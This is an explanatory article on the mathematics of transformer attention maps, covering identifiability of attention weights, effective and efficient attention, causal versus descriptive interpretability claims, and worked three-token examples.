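# Mathematical support and sample size in visual studies of transformer attention

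## What an attention map shows and what people claim from it

An attention map is a picture of numbers that a transformer computes while it processes an input. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes one attention weight for every position it can read from, and these weights add up to 1. An attention map is usually a heatmap in which each row is an attending token, each column is a token that receives attention, and darker cells mark larger weights.

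Researchers have drawn conclusions from attention maps since transformers were introduced. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture, printed maps for a few sentences in an appendix and concluded that the heads "clearly learned to perform different tasks". A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), lists several tools that display attention as a form of explanation, but cautions that attention scores may not identify explanations. How strong a claim a map can support depends on how attention weights are mathematically related to the model's output, and on whether a pattern seen in a few inputs generalizes statistically to unexamined ones.

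### How one head computes its output

An attention head uses learned matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the receiving position with the keys at the positions it might draw from. The values are the content that the head passes from those positions to the receiving one.

Suppose the head is working on position $i$. It takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each position $j$, which means that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, and the result is the score:

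$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. Keys in the original transformer had 64 entries, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and a gap of that size between scores is enough to put nearly all the attention on one position.

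A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights in a row add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Finally it multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix, which brings the result back to the length of the model's own vectors.

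In an example with three tokens, the third attends to all three, and its scores after the division are 0, 0.69 and 0.69. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses a single number for each value and omits the output matrix.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $e$ to the power of the score | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value | 1 | 0 | 3 |
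| Weight times value | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The last line adds up to 1.4, and that is the head's output at the third token.

In a heatmap that runs from white at 0 to black at 1, this row would be one pale grey cell and two darker cells of exactly the same grey. The heatmap would not show the values, so a reader could not tell that the second token contributes nothing to the 1.4 while the third contributes 1.2. It would not show the scores either. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5, 5.69 and 5.69 would produce the same row. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this property in its own display.

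### Heads, layers and the two circuits

A transformer stacks many layers, each of which runs several attention heads in parallel. The original model had eight heads in each attention layer. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model used in much of the early work on attention maps, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for every input. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers transform the vector at each position separately and produce no attention maps.

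*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. The usual formula for a layer joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. The paper shows that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, which is why it makes sense to discuss one head at a time. The residual stream also makes the labels on a heatmap harder to interpret. In a late layer, the column labeled with a word refers to the stream at that word's position, and earlier layers may have added a good deal to that stream from other positions.

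Models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of 0. The resulting heatmap is a triangle, with the upper right half empty. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row always holds a single weight of 1, whatever the head has learned. In the three-token example, the mask removes nothing from the attending token's row because that token comes last.

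Elhage and colleagues also split each head into two parts. The QK circuit combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head copies from those positions. In the example, the scores and weights come from the QK circuit, and the values 1, 0 and 3 come from the OV circuit. An attention map therefore shows only what the QK circuit produces.

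Their small one-layer models, which had attention heads but no feed-forward layers, illustrate this division. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit lets both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but the OV circuit's contribution to the prediction depends only on "keep". The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. The attention map for "keep … in" would show a sensible link between the two words but not the unwanted increase in the probability of "bay".

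### Ways of drawing attention

Besides the heatmap, the most common display is the line diagram. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) draw the attending tokens in a column on the left and the tokens that receive attention on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. They also print a grid of thumbnails, with one row per layer and one thumbnail per head, so that readers can compare the coarse shapes. A third display shows how the individual entries of queries and keys produce a weight. Certain shapes recur in heatmaps. A diagonal one step below the main diagonal means that each token attends to the one before it, and a vertical stripe means that many tokens attend to the same token.

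Another kind of heatmap looks similar, but its rows are layers, its columns are heads, and each cell holds a summary number for a whole head. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses such a grid to show how important each head is to the task, and colours the words of a text in a separate panel. That panel can show either attention weights or an attribution score, which estimates from gradients how much each token influenced the prediction. Showing attention and attribution separately is sound because they are different quantities.

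Most of these displays show one input at a time, although a few, such as AttentionViz, plot many inputs together. Whoever makes the picture has to choose an input and then a head, and choosing the head has become harder as models have grown. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, counted the maps that a single input yields in StarCoder2, a family of models for program code. The version with 3 billion parameters produces 720 maps, the version with 7 billion produces 1,152 and the version with 15 billion produces 1,920. A figure with three heads therefore shows less than half a percent of the smallest model's maps for that input.

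Averaging over heads avoids the choice, but the average can show a pattern that no head computed. If one head puts all its weight on the first token and another puts all of it on the second, the average shows an even split. Attention rollout, a method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with a matrix in which every token attends only to itself, and combines the layers. That matrix stands for the residual stream, which carries each vector forward unchanged. In the example, the mixing changes the third token's weights from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the token now seems to attend mainly to itself. This change comes from the fixed half share, which is a convention and not a measurement of how much the head added to the stream.

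The colour scale can change what an attention map appears to show. A few tokens tend to receive most of the attention in a head, and on a linear scale everything else fades to white. Katzy and colleagues therefore take logarithms, which preserve the order of the weights and make faint structure visible. On such a scale the step from 0.001 to 0.01 covers as much of the colour range as the step from 0.1 to 1, so a conspicuous stripe can consist of very small weights. Vig and Belinkov faced a related problem in GPT-2, where an average of 57% of the attention went to the first token of a sentence. They excluded that token from their statistics because, in their view, heads attend to it by default when the input contains nothing relevant to them. Each of these decisions is defensible, but a reader who does not know about them can easily misread the picture.

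### Descriptive, explanatory and general claims

People use the same heatmap to support claims of very different strength. A descriptive claim is about one head on one input, for example, that the head gave 0.4 of its attention to the second token. An explanatory claim is that a token mattered to the output. A general claim is about what the head does across inputs, for example, that it links pronouns to the nouns they stand for.

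A descriptive claim needs little evidence beyond the map itself, provided the caption names the model, layer, head and scale. Vaswani and colleagues write under one picture that many heads in the fifth of six layers attend from "making" to the distant words "more difficult", and the picture is enough to establish this for the sentence shown. Under the next picture, they describe two heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a word such as "its" refers to. This is a general claim, but the evidence is still one sentence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, would allow the map to suggest such a hypothesis. They hold that attention visualisation shows what the model attended to, and that a claim about importance requires an experiment that changes something inside the model.

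Many users of these tools want to explain a model's predictions. Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) built *VisQA*, a tool for inspecting models that answer questions about images. Their working hypothesis was that the reasoning steps behind a prediction can be observed in attention distributions. Users can also switch off parts of the attention and see whether the answer changes. This provides much better evidence than the colours in an attention map because it tests whether the attention affected the answer.

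Even then, "mattered" needs a definition. In the three-token example, if a researcher deletes the second token's contribution and leaves the other weights alone, the output stays at 1.4 and the token appears irrelevant. If she instead masks the token before the softmax, the remaining weights are rescaled to one third on the first token and two thirds on the third, and the output rises to about 2.33. The second token contributed nothing itself but took weight away from a token that did. Both experiments are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating and which interventions define it, and this example suggests why. The head's output is also only one term in a long sum, so changing it may not change the model's answer.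 And where different weights can produce the same output, the map shown may be only one of several consistent with that output.

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations show that two things occur together, interventions show what a change causes, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one, so an attention map, which is an observation, cannot by itself support an interventional or counterfactual claim. With a neural network, a researcher can test a counterfactual by running the same input again with the change made, but this shows the effect only for that change and that input.

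A general claim needs a sample of inputs and a reason to think the sample resembles the inputs the claim is about. Elhage and colleagues caution that their own figure, which shows attention on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, cannot give high confidence about how heads behave in general because it covers a single text. Vig and Belinkov used a larger sample. Their line diagram of layer 4, head 11 in GPT-2 shows each token attending to the one before it. Over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, this head's attention varied less with the content of the text than any other head's, which supports calling it a previous-token head. The same head also scored highest for agreement with grammar, so someone who looked at only a few well-chosen sentences could have mistaken it for a syntax head. It placed 42% of its attention on pairs of words with a direct grammatical link because neighbouring words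 have such a link 42% of the time in that corpus.

A general claim about function also needs interventions across the sample. *RECAP* (2026), a study of models that reason over images and text, attempts to provide several kinds of evidence. It uses layer-by-head heatmaps to locate a small group of "revisit" heads. In each model, the top ten carry at least 53% of the relevant attention signal but are at most 4% of all heads, and the ranking of heads is similar across separately trained copies (a rank correlation of at least 0.74). A simple classifier that reads these heads' outputs predicts whether the next 20 tokens will be correct with a score of about 0.67, where chance is 0.5 and randomly chosen heads reach at most 0.55. This result is modest and shows only what information the outputs contain. The claim that the heads contribute to the model's answers depends on the study's causal intervention.

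## Whether the output determines the attention weights

In the three-token example, the head gave weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to tokens with values 1, 0 and 3, and its output was 1.4. Weights of 0.77, 0.02 and 0.21 also add up to 1 and give the same output. The two rows would look very different on a heatmap, with the first token's cell the palest in one row and by far the darkest in the other. But the later layers would receive the same number, so the model's answer would not change.

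Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when different attention weights can produce the same output in a real transformer. They call a head's attention weights for a given input identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if different values always produce different predictions. Attention weights are not parameters, since the head computes them afresh for every input, but the same question applies to them. If the number of input tokens exceeds the head dimension (the number of entries in a value vector) by at least two, other weights can in general produce the same output.

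### The proof

The proof starts by writing the head's output as a product of two matrices, $AT$. The matrix $A$ holds the attention weights, with one row for each attending token. The matrix $T$ has one row for each token that receives attention. This row is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and it is what the head would add to the residual stream if that token received all the weight. In the example, the third row of $A$ is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and $T$ is a single column with the entries 1, 0 and 3.

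The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, the number of entries in a value vector. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The output matrix maps each value vector to a vector of the residual stream's length, but this cannot increase the number of independent rows. In BERT-Base, the Google language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, value vectors have 64 entries and vectors in the residual stream have 768, so at most 64 rows of $T$ are independent, however long the input.

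If the input has $n$ tokens and $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows of $T$ must therefore be weighted sums of others. A head could take weight away from one token and spread it over others in such a way that the output stays the same. In symbols, there are changes $\tilde{a}$ to a row of weights $a$ for which $\tilde{a}T = 0$, and so

$$(a + \tilde{a})T = aT.$$

These changes form the null space of $T$ (strictly the left null space, because $\tilde{a}$ multiplies $T$ from the left). Its dimension, the number of independent changes, is $n$ minus the rank of $T$. The rank is at most $d_v$, so the dimension is at least $n - d_v$. In the example, the dimension is $3 - 1 = 2$. One of the two independent changes raises the second token's weight and leaves the others alone, which has no effect on the output because that token's value is 0.

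But that change would make the weights add up to more than 1, and softmax cannot produce such weights. In the last part of the proof, Brunner and colleagues therefore attach a column of ones to $T$ and look for changes that give zero when multiplied by $[T, 1]$. Because of the extra column, the entries of each such change add up to 0, so the weights still add up to 1. The column can raise the rank by at most one, so the space of these changes still has dimension at least $n - d_v - 1$. In the example a single direction remains, (−3, 2, 1). Its entries add up to 0, and so do their products with the values, since −3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 0.

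The weights must also stay positive. All of them start above 0, so a small enough step either way along (−3, 2, 1) is always possible. Starting from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the weights can move by up to 0.067 times this vector before the first reaches 0, or by up to 0.2 times it in the opposite direction before the second does. The first token's weight could therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8, the second's between 0 and 0.53, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.47. The weights at the start of this section lie near one end of the possible range.

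The theorem guarantees that alternatives exist, but they may all be close to the original. If three tokens have values of 1, 0 and 3 and weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the third weight can only move between 0.975 and 0.983 without changing the output. If the weights are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 1.01, and weights of 0, 0.663 and 0.337 give the same output to two decimal places. A mixture of the other two tokens can replace the first because its value lies between theirs, but no mixture can replace the token with the highest value. Whether a very dark cell is safe to interpret therefore depends on the values, which the heatmap does not show.

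For inputs no longer than the head dimension, the bound allows the null space to contain only zero. The weights for such an input are unique if all rows of $T$ are independent, but two tokens with identical value vectors would break this condition even in a very short input. The theorem therefore does not show that the weights are non-unique in a heatmap of a 15-word sentence from a model with 64-entry value vectors, and many published illustrations use sentences of about that length.

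### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues also propose a way to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row of weights into a component inside the null space of $T$ and a component at right angles to it, and call the second component effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(A),$$

where $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the null space. Multiplying $A^{\perp}$ by $T$ gives exactly the head's output.

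In the example, every vector at right angles to the null space is a multiple of (1, 0, 3). The multiplier is the output divided by the sum of the squared values, 1.4 / 10 = 0.14, so the effective attention is (0.14, 0, 0.42). The weights 0.77, 0.02 and 0.21 give the same effective attention because they produce the same output. The second token had as much raw attention as the third, but its effective attention is zero, as it is for any token whose value vector is zero.

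The three numbers add up to 0.56 rather than 1, so they are no longer shares of a whole. Effective attention can also be negative. Brunner and colleagues accept both properties and suggest that the sign may carry useful information. Adding the same constant to every value also changes effective attention, which is a less obvious problem. If every value in the example rises by 1, to 2, 1 and 4, the output rises by exactly 1 whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to 1. The shift does not affect which token the head draws on, but the effective attention changes to about 0.23, 0.11 and 0.46, so the second token is no longer at zero.

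Brunner and colleagues measured the correlation between raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. BERT has no causal mask, so every token attends to the whole input. Below 64 tokens, raw and effective attention are identical. Above that, the correlation falls as passages grow longer, as the theory predicts, since at 128 tokens at least half of the dimensions in a row of weights belong to the null space.

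They then repeated an earlier analysis of what BERT attends to. BERT's input format adds a classification token at the beginning and a separator token after each segment of text. The earlier analysis had found that the separator receives a lot of attention in the middle layers, and its authors suspected from gradients that this attention has no effect. In effective attention, the peak on the separator disappears, as does a sharp peak on full stops and commas in layers 10 to 12. The separator looks like an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its meaning. Vig and Belinkov had a similar suspicion about the first token in GPT-2 and excluded it from their statistics. For BERT's separator, researchers can check the suspicion by calculating effective attention.

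Brunner and colleagues also show the maps of one head in layer 4 for one passage. There the weights on both special tokens vanish, and the largest remaining off-diagonal weight links the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away, which refers to the same people as the verb's own object. They warn against extrapolating from a single observation.

Sun and Marasović (2021) tested the idea on more data in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* and found that the warning was justified. They trained BERT on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, and computed effective attention for the test inputs. In the last layer, at the position of the classification token, the separator was among the two most attended token types on four of the five tasks in raw attention. With effective attention, it dropped out of the top two on every task except SST-2,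 which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Punctuation also received less attention, while nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. But the classification token received about as much effective attention as raw attention, contrary to what the single passage had suggested.

Sun and Marasović also sorted about a thousand maps by shape, using an image classifier that other researchers had trained on 400 hand-labelled BERT maps. The two most relevant shapes are vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to the special tokens, and blocks, which reflect attention within one of the two input sentences.

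| Task | Stripes, raw | Stripes, effective | Blocks, raw | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

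The change is large on four tasks. SST-2 is again the exception, perhaps because its inputs are single sentences and shorter inputs leave less to remove. The percentages also depend on a classifier trained on raw maps. Effective maps contain negative numbers and have a different spread, so some of the shift from stripes to blocks could come from the classifier. The result for the separator in the last layer does not depend on the classifier, because it uses the weights themselves.

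Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers in general. It takes more computation, since each of BERT's 144 heads needs a separate matrix decomposition for every input. They suggest using a subset of the data where this is too slow.

### From non-uniqueness to "maps do not explain"

People often cite the theorem as a reason to distrust attention maps altogether. Brunner and colleagues are more careful and write that explanations based on attention "may be unwarranted" when the weights are not identifiable. The stronger argument needs three premises:

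1. On a long enough input, many different sets of weights would have given the same head output.
2. The rest of the model receives only the head's output, so it would have given the same answer with any of these sets.
3. If part of a computation could have been different without changing the answer, it does not explain the answer.

If the output does not determine the attention weights, the weights in an attention map would not explain the model's answer. Researchers have made a similar argument from experiments rather than algebra, by searching for very different "adversarial" weights that leave a prediction almost unchanged.

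Premise 2 is sound for a single head. The weights have no other route into the rest of the model.

Premise 3 is much weaker. During the forward pass, the model computed one definite set of weights, and those weights produced the output. Similarly, if someone adds 3 and 7 to get 10, the numbers added were 3 and 7, even though 4 and 6 would also have given 10. Non-uniqueness is a serious obstacle to inferring the weights from the output alone, but a researcher who draws a heatmap reads the weights directly from the model.

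Some changes to the weights leave the output the same, but the premise also assumes that any change would. For a BERT head with an input of 128 tokens, a row of weights can change in 127 independent ways that keep its total at 1. At least 63 of these leave the output the same, but up to 64 do not, so most arbitrary changes to the row would alter the output. The theorem does undermine explanations that rest on the size of a single weight. For example, "The output was 1.4 because the second token received 0.4" is a poor explanation if the second token could have received 0.02 and adjusting the other weights would have kept the output at 1.4.

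Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object to the first premise, pointing out that the proof covers only how a head uses its weights, not how it produces them. Because each score is a dot product of a query and a key, the full matrix of scores for an input has rank at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The head can produce an alternative set of weights only if some score matrix within this limit yields it. Brunner and colleagues check that the weights in each alternative set are positive and add up to 1, but they do not check that such a score matrix exists.

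To see whether the omission matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention weight matrices and used logarithms to calculate the scores each would require. Every alternative required a score matrix whose rank equalled the number of tokens, but the head could produce only score matrices with a rank of at most 64, so it could not have produced any of the alternatives.

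This test provides limited evidence because its alternatives were random combinations of null-space directions, and random matrices almost always have full rank. A deliberate search might still find low-rank alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues postulate, without proof, that weights become more identifiable as keys get smaller, but they state that the weights remain prone to being non-unique.

A rough count of free numbers supports both of their points. For 128 tokens, a score matrix of rank 64 has 64 × (256 − 64) = 12,288 free numbers, and the output of a head with 64-entry values fixes 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers. The matrix has more free numbers than the output fixes, so alternatives should generally exist even under the stricter rule. With keys of 32 entries, the score matrix would have only 7,168 free numbers, fewer than the output fixes. Whether the head could have attended differently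 also depends on which parts of it a researcher allows to vary. If she keeps all the keys fixed and changes only one token's query, she has 64 numbers to adjust and 64 output numbers to match, which in general leaves no alternative close to the original weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried two changes to the architecture that make weights easier to identify. The first shrinks the keys. The second lengthens the value vectors from 64 entries to 512 and adds up the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. Neither harmed accuracy on ten text-classification datasets. On the film reviews, the ordinary design was more accurate with one-entry keys (88.4%) than with 64-entry keys (80.3%). These were small models trained from scratch on fairly easy tasks, and the researchers suspect that harder tasks may need larger keys. The longer value vectors should have made weights unique for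 inputs of up to 512 tokens, but in a trained model this held only up to about 380. Their explanation is that words that occur together have related meanings, so in a long text some value vectors are combinations of others.

Causal masks also limit the first premise, because the proof applies to each row of weights separately and, in a model that generates text, the token at position $i$ has only $i$ weights. With 64-entry value vectors, as in GPT-2 small, the theorem guarantees alternative weights only from the 66th position on. It therefore applies to no rows in a heatmap of a 20-token sentence, and to the last 959 rows when the input fills GPT-2's 1,024-token window.

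The mask also affects how to compute effective attention. Suppose the second token in the example divides its attention evenly between itself and the first token. Its weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its output is 0.5. A projection that uses all three values gives an effective attention of 0.05, 0 and 0.15, which assigns the largest share to a token that the mask hides. Using only the two visible values gives the correct result, 0.5 and 0. Brunner and colleagues suggest that their analysis extends easily to models such as GPT, but the calculation has to be done separately for each row.

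### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal case against attention as explanation. They propose a modified version of the weights called efficient attention. Brunner and colleagues' effective attention removes everything in the null space of $T$, while efficient attention removes only the null space of $[T, 1]$, which contains the changes that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights. Two sets of weights with the same output still have the same efficient attention, and its weights still sum to 1.

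Naim and Asher go further and state that efficient attention matrices are probability distributions, explicitly contrasting them with effective attention. A probability distribution must add up to 1 and have no negative entries. Efficient attention weights add up to 1 but can be negative, as the three-token example shows.

With values of 1, 0 and 3, the only direction to remove is (−3, 2, 1). For the weights 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the projection onto this direction is 0.97 / 14, or about 0.069, times (−3, 2, 1). Subtracting it leaves about 0.22, −0.13 and 0.91. These numbers add up to 1 and reproduce the head's output of 2.95, but the second is negative.

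| Raw weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.14, 0, 0.42 | 0.33, 0.31, 0.36 |
| 0.77, 0.02, 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.14, 0, 0.42 | 0.33, 0.31, 0.36 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 2.95 | 0.30, 0, 0.89 | 0.22, −0.13, 0.91 |

The claim is still in the abstract of the published version, from the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. One counterexample refutes it as a general statement but does not show how often negative weights occur in trained models. They are most likely where the raw weights are very uneven, because the projection can easily shift a small weight below 0.

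Efficient attention is also hard to read as an explanation because it is as close to uniform as the output permits. Of all the sets of numbers that add up to 1 and give the same output, it has the smallest sum of squares, and numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The second token therefore receives 0.31 in the first row of the table, even though its value is 0. Brunner and colleagues considered using efficient attention but decided against it because they did not see how to interpret it.

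Efficient attention has one advantage over effective attention. It does not change when the same constant is added to every value, so it avoids the arbitrary zero point described above. Naim and Asher also argue that efficient attention has a causal role in the model's predictions. Replacing the raw weights with the efficient ones would not change the predictions, but this follows from the algebra and is true of any set of weights with the same output. It therefore cannot show that the efficient weights are the ones that explain the predictions.

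### From one input to every input

So far we have compared weights on a single input. But a model has to produce outputs for every input, and an alternative that works for one input may fail on another. *Finite Probes Suffice* shows how much difference it makes to consider all inputs.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) includes an algorithm that recovers the attention weights of a one-layer, one-head model from its outputs on chosen inputs. The algorithm first uses single-token inputs. The only token must receive a weight of 1, so these outputs give the value vectors directly. The algorithm then uses one input with one more token than the value vectors have entries. At this length the matrix $[T, 1]$ can be square and invertible, in which case the output determines the weights. The logarithms of their ratios give the scores. If the input were one token longer, the theorem of Brunner and colleagues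 would apply and the weights would no longer be unique.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that the behaviour of a multi-head layer over all inputs distinguishes heads with different score matrices. If two heads attend in exactly the same way, however, that behaviour determines only the sum of their contributions, and no choice of inputs can reveal what each head contributes.

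For deeper networks, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) conjectured in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that the function from inputs to outputs generally determines how each layer computes its scores. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) proved a version that covers softmax. Apart from certain exceptional cases, two stacks of attention layers that give the same outputs for all inputs must have the same score matrices, when these are written in terms of the original input, and therefore the same attention maps.

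The result holds for layers with one head each, no causal mask, no feed-forward layers and no residual stream, which are much simpler than a working language model. Konda expands the output in powers of the input around zero and finds that the scores of the last layer first appear at degree 3 with one layer, 7 with two, 19 with three and 55 with four. For small inputs, a term of degree 55 is far too small to measure. Even for these simple layers, then, the function may determine the attention weights in principle even if no practical measurement of the output can recover them.

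### Models that solve the same task with different maps

Researchers usually know only that two models perform a task well, and seldom that they compute exactly the same function. They then form an idea of what the attention should look like. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this reasoning on a task simple enough to prove results about. They call a method "myopic" if it looks at one component at a time, such as a single head or weight matrix.

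The task uses sequences of balanced brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The study limits how deeply brackets can nest, and the model has to predict the next bracket. Which closing bracket is allowed depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. A programmer would keep open brackets on a stack and remove each one when its matching closing bracket appears. One would hope to see a similar pattern in the attention map, with each token attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier work had reported maps of this kind.

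Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Their main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length if and only if it satisfies a balance condition. This condition requires the contributions of "[" and its matching "]" to cancel, so that a closed pair has no net influence on the prediction.

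The proof that balance is necessary starts with a sequence that ends in a closing bracket and repeatedly inserts a matched pair into it. The correct prediction never changes, but if each inserted pair left even a small remainder, the remainders would accumulate. Because the model rescales the attention output to a fixed length before using it, the growing remainder would eventually crowd out everything else, including the information about which bracket is still open. The model would then make mistakes on long sequences.

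The condition restricts the attention map very little, and can hold even if every token attends equally to all the tokens before it. In the sequence "([]", for example, a head with uniform attention adds up the value vectors of all three brackets in equal parts. If the vector for "]" is the negative of the vector for "[", those two cancel and only the vector for "(" remains, so the feed-forward layers can work out which bracket must close next. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate bracket sequences of any length, and the models they trained with attention fixed in this way were more than 99% accurate. A heatmap of such a model's attention would be an even grey in every row. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the model ignores the structure of the brackets, even though the value vectors and feed-forward layers track it correctly.

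Training does not necessarily use this freedom, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted the final bracket of a test sequence with at least 97% accuracy. Most of their second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack, and the maps changed with the random starting weights.

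To measure the variation, the researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting maps for one sequence of 16 brackets. For each pair of maps, they summed the squared differences between corresponding cells. The average was 2.20 for models that receive information about token positions and 2.27 for models that do not, compared with 2.85 for pairs of completely random maps. Describing these models' maps as "nearly random" is therefore slightly exaggerated but not misleading.

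When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The theorem describes these models most closely, and it permits a wide variety of maps for them. Training still led to similar maps from different starting points, although the maps differed with the encoding of type and depth and with the learning rate. The number of possible solutions is therefore a poor guide to how much trained models will vary, because that also depends on the architecture and the training, which the theorem does not cover.

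Balance was more informative than how the attention map looked. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, far longer than any in training, models with a larger imbalance made more mistakes. Training with an extra penalty for predictions that change when matched brackets are added to the front of a sequence reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy. Researchers cannot measure balance from attention maps alone, because it also involves the value vectors.

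The evidence comes from small models and an artificial language, and Wen and colleagues say that interpretable patterns can still emerge. Their work does mean that one cannot infer from good performance on a task with a clear structure that the attention map will show that structure, or from a map without the structure that the model has failed to learn it. Their work also compares different models. It does not show that a given model's map misrepresents that model, because the map displays the model's actual weights.

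## What an attention weight leaves out

An attention map does not show values, so the second and third tokens in the three-token example look alike even though they contribute 0 and 1.2 to the head's output. In a real head each value is a vector, and comparing contributions requires a measure of vector size.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use its length. They write the head's output at position $i$ as a sum with one term per token, and measure how long each term is:

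$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O, \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. In the example, the three lengths are 0.2, 0 and 1.2.

If $f(x)$ had the same length for every token, the contributions would be proportional to the weights and the heatmap would need no correction. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

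For BERT's separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so its vector tends to be short where its weight is large, and it contributes little. For tokens other than punctuation and special tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but their weights hardly depended on frequency. Attention maps therefore can't show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words. Vector lengths are also informative for inputs shorter than the head dimension, unlike effective attention.

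Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model, used its attention to pair each English word with a German one, and checked the results against pairs marked by human annotators. In the best layer, pairing by largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and pairing by largest contribution gave 25.0%. Both figures come from pairing the German word with the English word the model had just read. When they paired it with the English word the model was about to produce, contributions still did better than weights (41.4% against 47.7%), but the layer with the largest average contribution had an error rate of 83%, so a large contribution doesn't guarantee that a layer does what a researcher is looking for.

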